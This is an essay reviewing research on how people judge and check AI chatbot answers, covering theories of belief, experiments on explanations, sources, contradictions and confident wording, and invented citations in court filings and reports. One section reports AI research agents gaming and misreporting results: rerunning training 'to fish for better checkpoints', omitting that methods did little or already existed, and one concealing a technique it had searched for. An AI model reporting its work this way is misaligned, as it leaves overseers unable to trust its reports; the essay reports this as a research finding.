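Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues proposed the theory of epistemic vigilance in 2010, and Mercier defended it in a 2020 book. Porot and Mandelbaum, who disagree with the theory, summarise the argument for it in *Belief*. Listeners gain a great deal from communication, but speakers can be ignorant or dishonest. Communication could not have evolved unless listeners could protect themselves, so people must have efficient ways to judge speakers and to compare what they hear with what they already believe. Levine also starts from the benefits of communication but concludes that assessing everything would take too much effort. The two positions are closer if some checks take almost no effort.

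Several experiments suggest that acceptance is not always automatic. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann, in *You don't have to believe*, tested Gilbert's theory in four experiments and found that people quickly rejected statements that conflict with things they know well, such as "soft soap is edible", even when distracted. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov found in 2005 that the Spinozan pattern also depends on whether knowing that a statement is false tells people anything. Someone who learns that "Amy is liberal" is false can remember that Amy is conservative, but learning that a twyrin is not a doctor leaves nothing useful to remember. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated Gilbert's Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true more often than the reverse when the statements were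 plausible, and true statements for false more often when they were implausible.

These results count against the claim that people always start from belief, but they offer little reassurance about AI. People need to know a subject to reject a false statement about it quickly, and they often consult a chatbot because they don't know the subject. A language model's false statements also tend to be plausible. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar point of law, like Gilbert's students learning the word for doctor, has little knowledge to check the answer against.

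Porot and Mandelbaum acknowledge that people reject many implausible claims. They attribute this to a separate, effortful process that people use mainly when they feel their beliefs are under attack. If so, people might argue with a chatbot about religion but accept whatever it tells them about tax deadlines. As evidence that belief comes easily, they point out that people rate a statement as more true when it is repeated, even one as absurd as "The Earth is a perfect square", though a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that people believe it.

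Some brain imaging evidence also supports the Spinozan side. *Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex* reports an experiment in which 70 people played a version of the shell game, where an object is hidden and players track where it might be. The right inferior prefrontal cortex was more active when players thought about a possible location without believing the object was there. This fits the idea that disbelief takes an additional step, but it could also mean that imagining something takes more effort than believing it, even if belief doesn't come first.

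### What each account predicts about AI

The researchers developed these accounts for human speakers or for statements in general, so the predictions in this table are extensions of their views.

| | Spinozan | Adaptive lie detector | Epistemic vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn that an AI system is often wrong | They still believe each answer at first, but may reject more answers afterwards | They accept less, especially when they cannot judge the answer itself | They accept less, because they take the source into account |
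| Something distracts them | They accept more, even after a warning | They guess more, in the direction that their expectations suggest | Little changes if they know the subject |
| They have never used such a system | They start with belief | They start from whatever they expect of it | They start from how plausible and reliable it seems |

All three accounts are consistent with people accepting fewer answers once they know a system makes mistakes. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode the chatbot more often when they were paid and saw which answers were wrong, but this does not favour any of the accounts. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to test what people do when they know a system is unreliable but cannot judge a particular answer themselves.

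Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, came close to this, though with advertisements. They showed 208 people 60 claims about made-up brands, with badges showing which ones a consumer institute had supposedly found true or false. One group saw 36 claims marked true and 12 marked false, the other saw the reverse, and both saw 12 with no badge. In a later memory test, participants sometimes had to guess whether a claim's badge had said "true" or "false". The researchers estimated that the group shown mostly true claims guessed "true" about 70% of the time, and the group shown mostly false claims a little over 25%. People can therefore learn how often a source is wrong and use that knowledge when they have to guess. The experiment did not test whether participants had briefly believed each claim when they first read it, and people may give up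 their trust in advertising more easily than their trust in a chatbot.

Distracting people who already expect errors would be a better test, because the two accounts lead to opposite predictions. If users know a chatbot is usually wrong, distraction should make them accept more of its answers on the Spinozan account, but reject more, including correct ones, on Street's account. Street cites a 1997 study in which suspicious people judged about as many statements to be lies when distracted as when not. This counts against the idea that disbelief always takes more effort, but the statements came from people rather than AI systems.

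Shaw and Nave's 30-second deadline is the nearest equivalent with AI. It left people less time to reject the chatbot's wrong answers, but they did not follow those answers more often. This is weak evidence against the Spinozan account, because thirty seconds is long enough to reject an answer and participants decided for themselves when to consult the chatbot.

Marcoccia and colleagues' results don't fit well with another explanation, that people accept AI answers only because they have to guess. Street recommends letting people say "unsure" so that they don't guess when they lack evidence. Marcoccia's participants could always write "I don't know", but those with access to AI answers seldom did. Either they believed the chatbot or they preferred a doubtful answer to none. The option may also have meant something different to them than to Street and Kingstone's students, who were deciding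 whether someone had lied, not how to answer a question.

People's responses to a new kind of speaker are harder to test, because many participants in recent experiments will already have had opinions about chatbots. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Street's account and epistemic vigilance would predict this, but a Spinozan could say that people who distrust AI try harder to reject what they have already believed. Even someone who had never used a chatbot might expect it to be accurate because calculators are, so her first response would look the same whether she believed the chatbot automatically or made an informed guess. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by introducing an unfamiliar system to some people as reliable and to others as unreliable, and then distracting both groups while they read its first answers.

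## What inside an AI answer makes people doubt it?

Two of Levine's five triggers, incoherence and a demeanour that makes people suspicious, can come from an answer itself. A user can notice either without looking anything up. In experiments, contradictions make people doubt AI answers, though most people still accept answers that contain them. People also believe confident answers more than hesitant ones, and long answers more than short ones. But coherence and confidence are weak evidence that an answer is correct.

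### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, to find out which features of an answer affect how much people rely on it. Each participant had three questions to answer, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. They could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT gave them, but could not search the web themselves. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with 33 of those answers. They also ended up agreeing with 9 of the 13 wrong first answers.

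Participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as telling ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated itself. Asking a chatbot to reconsider is therefore a weak check and can strengthen belief in a false answer.

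When participants explained what made them rely on an answer, they mentioned its sources, any contradictions, and its explanation (the supporting details ChatGPT usually adds). Sources helped most often. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly despite an incorrect answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in 7 of these cases they had checked sources. One participant was calculating how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. She learned from the sources that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

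Sixteen people are too few to measure such effects, so Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 308 other people. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and wasn't told which answers were right. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared using real AI systems. The responses were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right on half of the questions.

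The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by almost 5. Sources were more useful because, without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that drop.

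When Theta gave answers without explanations or sources, people agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The study had no condition without Theta, so the table shows what explanations and sources add, but not how many people would have been wrong without Theta.

Sources can only expose an error if somebody reads them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered only 37.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who had no sources. People who open sources may already be more careful or suspicious, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

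These sources were also better than many that AI systems provide. The researchers found that all of them existed and were relevant, and that they tended to be accurate. The researchers warn that fake or broken links might have the opposite effect by making a wrong answer look well supported.

Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources, and 28 because it had no explanation. One called missing links "a red flag". Yet participants as a group agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers that had neither, so a missing source or explanation can make some people suspicious without stopping most from accepting a wrong answer.

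### Contradictions within an answer

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers contained a contradiction, compared with none of the 12 for right answers. One of the three stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

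Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers that had coherent explanations, about 73% of those with no explanation, and 69.7% of the contradictory ones. A contradiction therefore seems to have removed the persuasive effect of an explanation, without making people much more doubtful than they were when there was no explanation.

This comparison is less reliable than the one for sources. The contradictions arose by chance in the answers to three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less believable even without the contradictions. We also can't infer from the three in 12 how often wrong answers contain contradictions in ordinary use, because the researchers told ChatGPT which answer to justify. No right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not test whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.

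Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, reused Kim's questions with 604 people who seldom or never used chatbots, and put contradictions into half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Participants agreed with 85.2% of the coherent answers and 62.3% of the contradictory ones. They also took about 20 seconds longer with contradictory answers and wanted to ask a follow-up question 43.4% of the time, compared with 22.0% for coherent answers. Levine's theory predicts that suspicious people will behave this way.

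Suspicion of contradictory responses did not make people more accurate. They answered 45.1% of the questions correctly when the response was coherent and 44.9% when it was contradictory. The researchers had put contradictions into right and wrong answers equally often, so a contradiction did not indicate whether an answer was right. People who took it as a sign of error avoided some wrong answers but doubted about as many right ones.

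In ordinary use, doubting contradictory answers helps only if wrong answers contain contradictions more often than right ones do. That seems likely, but Kim's materials are weak evidence for it. All three contradictions in them appeared in wrong explanations, but there would be about a one in nine chance of that even if contradictions were equally common in right and wrong explanations.

A contradiction may also affect people more if they have been thinking about how chatbots work. Some of Chen's participants first watched a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines. They then agreed with only 57.1% of the contradictory answers but 87.3% of the coherent ones, so the video had not made them more sceptical in general. Videos that presented language models as tools or companions did not have this effect.

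### Contradictions between answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Users seldom see this because most chatbots show only one answer at a time.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tested whether seeing several AI answers to the same question affects people's trust. Nineteen people, nearly all of them graduate students, each considered one question with help from OpenAI's GPT-4. At different points they saw a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. After each, they rated how much they trusted the system and how human it seemed. The number of answers made no statistically significant difference to either rating.

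With 19 participants, the study was unlikely to detect anything but a large effect. Opposite reactions may also have cancelled out, because participants had different questions. Some asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and got the same main answer ten times. One of them took this as a sign that the model was very confident and perhaps had a reliable source, and another said she would not even check Google. Others asked about a logic puzzle and got ten answers that conflicted. One of them said a single answer would have inclined him to trust the system, but after ten he thought "it has no idea what it's talking about".

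Some participants did not see disagreement between answers as a bad sign. One who had asked who invented the light bulb thought the varied answers showed how much the system knew, "whether some of the facts are true or not". Another, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, said varied answers seemed more human, since a person asked the same thing ten times would also give different answers.

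These reactions are more reasonable than they may sound. Several inventors contributed to the light bulb, and there are many ways to improve a working life, so different answers to these questions can all be acceptable. Answers contradict each other only if they cannot all be true, and a reader may need to know the subject to tell whether they can. Someone who sees ten different accounts of an unfamiliar topic may therefore suppose that each adds something.

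Agreement between answers can also mislead people. The logic puzzle is about three unrelated women. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The puzzle asks which of them has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. In one set of ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight began by naming Keira, which is wrong because she is the oldest. A user who went with the majority would have been wrong. Reading the answers closely would have helped more, because several named Keira and then explained that her brother must be younger.

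A chatbot may contradict itself several messages after its original claim, so the user has to remember what it said earlier. People do catch some of these contradictions. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' chats with ChatGPT, reports that students often noticed wrong or contradictory answers and responded with a complaint or a follow-up question. One of Kim's participants saw ChatGPT date Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, questioned it for three more rounds, and reached the right answer. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), a student working with electronics describes a chatbot jumping "from pin number to pin number contradicting itself constantly". Because these examples include only contradictions that people noticed, they don't show how many went unnoticed.

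When an AI changes its answer, the change is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues note that language models often change their answers when a user challenges them or rewords the question. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may therefore cause the contradiction she then notices, and the first answer may have been right.

### Coherent but wrong

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. Here are two possible replies, shortened from the ones that Chen and colleagues used:

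- *Reply A:* No. Echidnas lay eggs, as platypuses do. However, it might be that all mammals give birth to live young, because of their complex reproductive systems.
- *Reply B:* Yes. The platypus lays eggs because of its unusual evolutionary history. No other mammal does, and that includes echidnas.

Reply A contradicts itself but gives the right answer, while Reply B is coherent but wrong. A reader who judges them by coherence will doubt the right answer and accept the wrong one. Rereading Reply B more carefully won't help her, because it is consistent throughout. She needs to know from another source that echidnas lay eggs. Then she can reject Reply B and tell which half of Reply A is correct.

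Coherence is weaker evidence than agreement with outside facts because an invented account can fit together as well as a true one. A contradiction proves that at least one statement is false, but it doesn't show which one, and the answer the user needs may still be true.

Coherence offers little reassurance that an answer is right. Suppose that a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and that five of the wrong answers and none of the right ones contain a contradiction. A reader who spots and rejects those five will still accept 95 answers, 15 of them wrong. The share of wrong answers among those she accepts falls only from 20% to about 16%.

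People put a lot of weight on consistency when they judge one another's honesty. *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder* calls this the "consistency heuristic", the belief that consistent accounts are true and inconsistent ones deceptive. The heuristic can fail because liars know about it. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) reports that in earlier studies, inconsistencies between interviews did not reveal lying, because liars deliberately repeated the same story. Inconsistencies became informative when interviewers used a strategy that made it hard for liars to repeat themselves.

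A chatbot can repeat an error without planning to, because its earlier answers are part of the text it uses to compute the next one. A second answer in the same conversation is therefore not an independent check. Asking again in a new conversation is a better test, and software can compare many such answers automatically. But if a model has learned a falsehood from its training data, it may repeat it every time.

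### Confident wording and length

Experiments on the wording and length of AI answers suggest that a chatbot's demeanour can be as misleading as a person's.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that language models' answers to questions were correct. In the first experiment, people saw the models' ordinary explanations, which barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own internal probabilities, which users do not normally see, were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations did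 not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of each answer, and give a long explanation, a short one or none. People thought an answer was more likely to be right when the wording was more certain. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but not better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants rated the right answer higher in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

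The wording in this experiment was unrelated to how likely the answer was to be right, so a hedge lowered people's confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. In the subset of ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, with hedges on doubtful answers and firm wording on probable ones, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy. Expressed uncertainty can therefore be a useful trigger for doubt if a system hedges when it is likely to be wrong.

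Even then, participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. The questions covered subjects such as physics and history, and most participants did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. They might have done better if they could have looked things up.

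In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, along with only the opening words of an AI system's response. The opening might be "I think it's" or something much firmer. Participants then chose, at least in principle, whether to rely on the response or look up the answer themselves. They never saw the answer, so they had little to go on except the wording.

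People chose to rely on firmly worded responses about 65% of the time. According to Rathi and colleagues, they relied even more often on responses with plain openings such as "The answer is", so an answer does not have to claim certainty to be believed. This matters because language models' answers rarely indicate how certain they are unless someone asks for that. Hedges made people less willing to rely on a response, but the effect was weaker in Japanese, in which hedging is more common. The same bilingual speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged response in Japanese than on a similar one in English.

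The researchers also used a large set of multiple-choice questions to measure how often firmly worded answers were wrong. When they prompted GPT-4o to express how sure it was, about 15% of its most confident answers were wrong, averaged over five languages. For two smaller models from Meta, the figures were 39% and 49%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain than when it hedged, but the Meta models were no more accurate when they sounded certain. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may match their wording to their accuracy better. Whether a confident tone is informative depends on the system, and users usually have no way of knowing how well a given system's tone tracks its accuracy.

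Models may sound so sure partly because of how they are trained. Developers commonly ask people to compare several answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), these raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. Steyvers and colleagues add that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations. If so, this training rewards confidence, length and detail, which keep people from becoming suspicious.

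Steyvers and colleagues suggest another explanation: once a model has produced an answer, the text most likely to follow supports it. This could make explanations of wrong answers both coherent and assured in tone.

### Fluent writing

Fluency, psychologists' word for how easily a person takes in a message, can affect belief without the reader noticing anything about tone. People tend to judge messages true when they process them easily, and most of the evidence for this comes from written text and images of objects (ten Brinke and Weisbuch, 2024, *How verbal-nonverbal consistency shapes the truth*). Chatbots write clearly even about things they get wrong. One student in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* had received code for a small circuit board, and the code looked correct but failed when tested.

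It is less clear how much fluency contributes to people's belief in chatbots. To measure this, researchers would need to give people the same claims in smooth and awkward versions and see which they checked. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes a "fluency trap" in which people cannot tell polished AI text from human writing, but the study did not measure or vary the text's fluency. Its 154 participants gave 918 ratings of short news items, using one slider to say whether a person or a machine had written an item and another to say whether it seemed legitimate or fake.

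Items from GPT-4 seemed the most human, averaging 0.20 on a scale from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely machine). The other models averaged between 0.44 and 0.58. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, scored 0.47, so newer models did not always seem more human. The study was small and observational, and all of the models are now old.

The GPT-4 result also concerns only the first slider. Who readers think wrote an item doesn't determine whether they believe it. Chatbot users nearly always know that they are reading a machine's answer, and they have to decide whether it is true.

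## When do outside facts and warnings lead people to check?

In the best-documented cases, people discovered false AI claims by comparing them with outside evidence, such as a database of court rulings or the log of an experiment. The person who made the comparison was usually an opponent, a judge or an evaluator, who had a reason to check that the AI's user lacked. Similarly, the students in Park and Levine's 2002 survey had mostly discovered lies through outside evidence and after a delay.

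### Invented court cases

Lawyers cite earlier rulings to support their arguments, and a language model asked for such rulings may invent some. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. He logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

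One of the earliest and best-known cases in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT to research a client's injury claim against an airline and cited at least six rulings that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged these, the two lawyers submitted supposed copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also produced. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

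Opposing lawyers do not always find the faults in a brief, even though they have good reason to look. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, a lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his briefs. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (2025), the court discovered that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The other side apparently learned of the problem only when the court ordered the lawyer to explain himself.

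In another California case, two lawyers and a judge all failed to catch invented rulings. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a dispute between former partners over shared custody of a dog. The woman's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The man's lawyer replied without questioning them and later cited them in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. On appeal, the man objected that the judge had relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that he had lost the right to object because his own lawyer had written the order.

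Thomas Wilkinson, a lawyer on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that lawyers used to double-check an opponent's citation perhaps only if it "seemed off or questionable", or if the point it supported was not routine. Truth-default theory predicts this habit, which fails to catch an invented case that looks ordinary. Some courts now expect lawyers to check every case the other side cites. Lawyers also have a financial reason to check. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found fake citations in their filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

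An English case shows how long an error can last when nobody has a reason to check. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), on 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, wrote up her decision to continue prosecuting a child. Her record cited a 2024 case called *R v J* three times. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The child's lawyers received the record on 7 October, five and a half months after it was written, and found that the case did not exist. By 15 October the prosecutor had admitted the error in a witness statement.

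The judges in that case did not say where the citation came from, but the *Guardian* understands that it came from an AI summary in internet search results. Showing that a citation is false does not show who or what produced it, which complicates any count of AI errors. Above the Law's *It’s not an AI hallucination, it’s lazy editing of a human paralegal* (2026) describes a New Jersey brief with wrong citations and quotations from the wrong cases. A paralegal had been drafting the brief, and although the mistakes looked like an AI system's, the judge concluded after months of investigation that nobody had used generative AI.

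### Commissioned reports and AI agents

A consultant's report usually has no opponent whose job is to attack it, so finding invented references depends more on chance. *Classroom edition 4 why do AI models hallucinate*, from the newsletter dustincoledata, describes three examples. In 2025, Deloitte delivered an A$439,000 report to an Australian government department. The report misspelled a judge's name, attributed words to her that she never wrote, and cited academic papers that did not exist. EY withdrew a report in May 2026 after 16 of its 27 citations turned out to be fabricated, misattributed or broken. KPMG withdrew one the next month, after an outside analysis could confirm only 5 of its 45 citations.

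Checking is as simple here as in court, since a reader only has to look for the paper or the judgment. It is less clear how long the errors lasted, but in each case the firm had already released the report.

Errors in the work of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can be much harder to find. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test of whether agents could do original AI research, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of specialised processor time to invent a better way to train AI models. The researchers compared the models' methods with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of that technique's gains, adjusted for how much it slowed training, and Fable's achieved no improvement.

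Both models reported better results than these. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. If a method does nothing and a single run has an even chance of beating the old score, the best of five runs will beat it about 97% of the time. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of its measurements, and Sol's did not mention them.

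Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". They were misleading mostly because they left out that the methods did little, already existed, or both. A reader could have confirmed many of the sentences individually without discovering this. The researchers had to check each result and read the agents' transcripts, in which Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). They also tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which had probably learned of the published technique in training. Its write-up did not mention the technique, but the record of its work showed that it had searched the code for the technique's name.

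The researchers caught all this before anyone relied on the write-ups, because the purpose of the test was to review them. A company using the same agents to save its researchers time would be less likely to read the transcripts.

### Errors that nobody discovered

All of these examples are errors that somebody found. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material, and he notes that the full number of fake citations must be larger. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* quotes a Texas judge who urged lawyers to report citation errors because unreported errors may "persist undetected". In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list with 101 entries. According to Bot Mutiny, he thinks these may be the "tip of the iceberg" because many lower courts never publish their decisions.

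Charlotin told Robert that 2,334 is not many cases, all things considered. He may be right, given how many documents people file in court. But the count doesn't measure how often AI systems invent court cases, or what share of the inventions anyone notices. The decline during 2026 is ambiguous for the same reason. Models may have improved, lawyers may have caught more errors before filing, or the errors may have become harder for judges to spot.

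Discovered errors also differ in kind from undiscovered ones. A fabricated court case is easy to expose because anyone who looks can check whether it exists. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that quietly hurt the client. A count of invented cases would not include a weak argument built on real ones, however much damage it did.

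A lawyer who looks up a chatbot's citation, finds nothing and deletes it leaves no public record of the error. Users may therefore catch far more errors than these cases suggest, and opponents and judges may seem more important than they are because they check in public.

### General and specific warnings

A warning can lead someone to check an answer that looks fine to her. Suppose that a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord must give, and it says one month. She might see any of three warnings:

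- A line under the chat box says that the chatbot can make mistakes.
- A note beside the answer says that notice periods have recently changed and that she should confirm this one.
- A housing adviser tells her that the period is two months.

The first applies equally to everything the chatbot has told her. The second identifies the claim to doubt and roughly why. The third gives her a competing answer from a person whose knowledge and motives she can consider. In Levine's terms, the note might be enough to make her suspicious, and the adviser's correction might also be enough to settle the matter.

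A constant disclaimer may fail to prompt checking because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it cannot help the tenant decide which to check. It also gives no error rate, so she cannot tell whether to expect a mistake every week or every year. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are wrong and she checks ten of them, there is about a 60% chance that all ten will be right, and she may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. After enough answers that cause no trouble, she may stop noticing the disclaimer at all.

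Now suppose that someone attaches a specific warning to 10 of the 100 answers, including four of the five wrong ones. If the tenant checks only those 10, she will find an error in four of them, instead of in one answer out of twenty, so she has good reason to take the next warning seriously. But the fifth wrong answer has no warning, and she may trust it more for that reason. Software that monitors AI output could issue such warnings, as could people.

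Recent experiments on AI answers bear on this difference only indirectly. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a video that presented language models as machines, which was a kind of general warning. The video made them more sceptical of contradictory answers but not of coherent ones. General information about chatbots may therefore make people respond more strongly to a visible fault without making them doubt an answer that seems sound.

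The feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment was closer to specific correction, but it always came too late to help with the problem it was about. If the feedback, and not just the pay that came with it, led people to override more of the chatbot's wrong answers, it must have done so by making them warier of the next answer.

Lawyers have had a general warning since 2023, when *Mata v. Avianca* made news around the world. The programmer Simon Willison expected the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against citing cases invented by a chatbot. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called this expectation naive. But the growth in such cases is weak evidence that the publicity failed, because many more people were using chatbots by 2025 and nobody counts the lawyers who read about the case and started checking.

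Some lawyers did not check properly even after a specific warning. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, opposing counsel reported 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. According to the NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lawyer responsible kept using flawed research methods and still did not check his citations. In *ai hallucinations*, Masnick describes how lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief in 2026 that contained more fake cases. These examples are extreme, and the news does not cover lawyers who fix a brief after a warning.

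A reason to check is not enough if the person then checks badly. The lawyers in *Mata* responded to a specific challenge by producing copies of the rulings from ChatGPT, the source of the error, when they needed to look in an independent record.

It may also matter who gives the warning. An opposing lawyer gains from discrediting a brief, so the brief's author could dismiss her warning as a tactic. This is a smaller problem when the warning is easy to verify. People could confirm that *R v J* did not exist without trusting the child's lawyers.

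### Who chooses the claims to check

Before giving a specific warning, someone has to choose which claim to warn about. Professional fact-checkers do this for politicians' statements. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) treats published fact-checks as triggers, meaning that they can prompt readers to question statements they would otherwise have believed. The researchers examined whether fact-checkers choose the same statements and reach the same verdicts.

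Researchers took 513 statements that Donald Trump made during his first presidency and that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. They looked for each one in *The Washington Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading claims by Trump. They found 77.4% of them, and the other 116 were missing, even though the *Post* had tried to evaluate every claim he made.

The *Post* may have checked some of those 116 statements and given them a mild rating. The researchers' copy of the database left out anything the *Post* had judged only slightly misleading. This might explain why half-true statements were missing most often, at 35% compared with about 20% in the other categories.

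Other fact-checkers overlapped much less with PolitiFact. In a random sample of 100 statements that PolitiFact had checked, FactCheck.org had covered 21 and Snopes 8, but neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether any of these statements was true. Fact-checkers differed more over how false a statement was. The correlation between PolitiFact's severity ratings and the *Post*'s was 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

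The four researchers also investigated ten of the statements without looking at published fact-checks. All four agreed on eight. On each of the other two, one researcher thought the evidence was too ambiguous to call the statement false.

Someone who relied on Snopes alone would therefore have had no warning about 92 of the 100 statements, even though its verdicts were sound. Choosing what to check is harder than checking it, and the choice often starts with somebody's doubt. One of PolitiFact's criteria is whether a typical person would hear the statement and wonder if it was true. The *Post* relies partly on tips from readers. Both methods favour statements that already sound suspicious, so a false statement that sounds ordinary is less likely to be chosen.

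Markowitz and colleagues studied what fact-checkers did, not how readers responded. They note that a fact-check is less useful as a trigger for suspicion if the public does not trust the people who wrote it.

Chatbot answers are harder to fact-check than speeches. One fact-check of a president's false statement can serve all the people who heard it, who may number in the millions. A chatbot may make a false statement to only one person, in a conversation nobody else sees, and may give the next person who asks a different answer. Fact-checkers can test a chatbot on common questions and publish how often it is wrong, but this gives the individual user another general warning.

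### Noticing a clash with what you know

A person who knows the subject may not need a warning to check. Cronkite News (2025) describes an appeal over Social Security benefits that cited cases such as *Brown v. Colvin* and *Wofford v. Berryhill*, which sounded plausible to a layman. Each had a case number and the initials of a real judge in the federal court for Arizona, but three of the cases did not exist. The judge found that 12 of the 19 citations in the brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Somebody who works in that court is much more likely than the client to suspect a problem, and knows where to look.

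*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) deliberately used reviewers who already knew the subject. The study gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' work. They rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and R&D World reports that their criticisms included unsupported conclusions and weak experimental design. Few readers could have judged the work so well, and finding errors this way takes a lot of work because the reviewers must first have done the research themselves.

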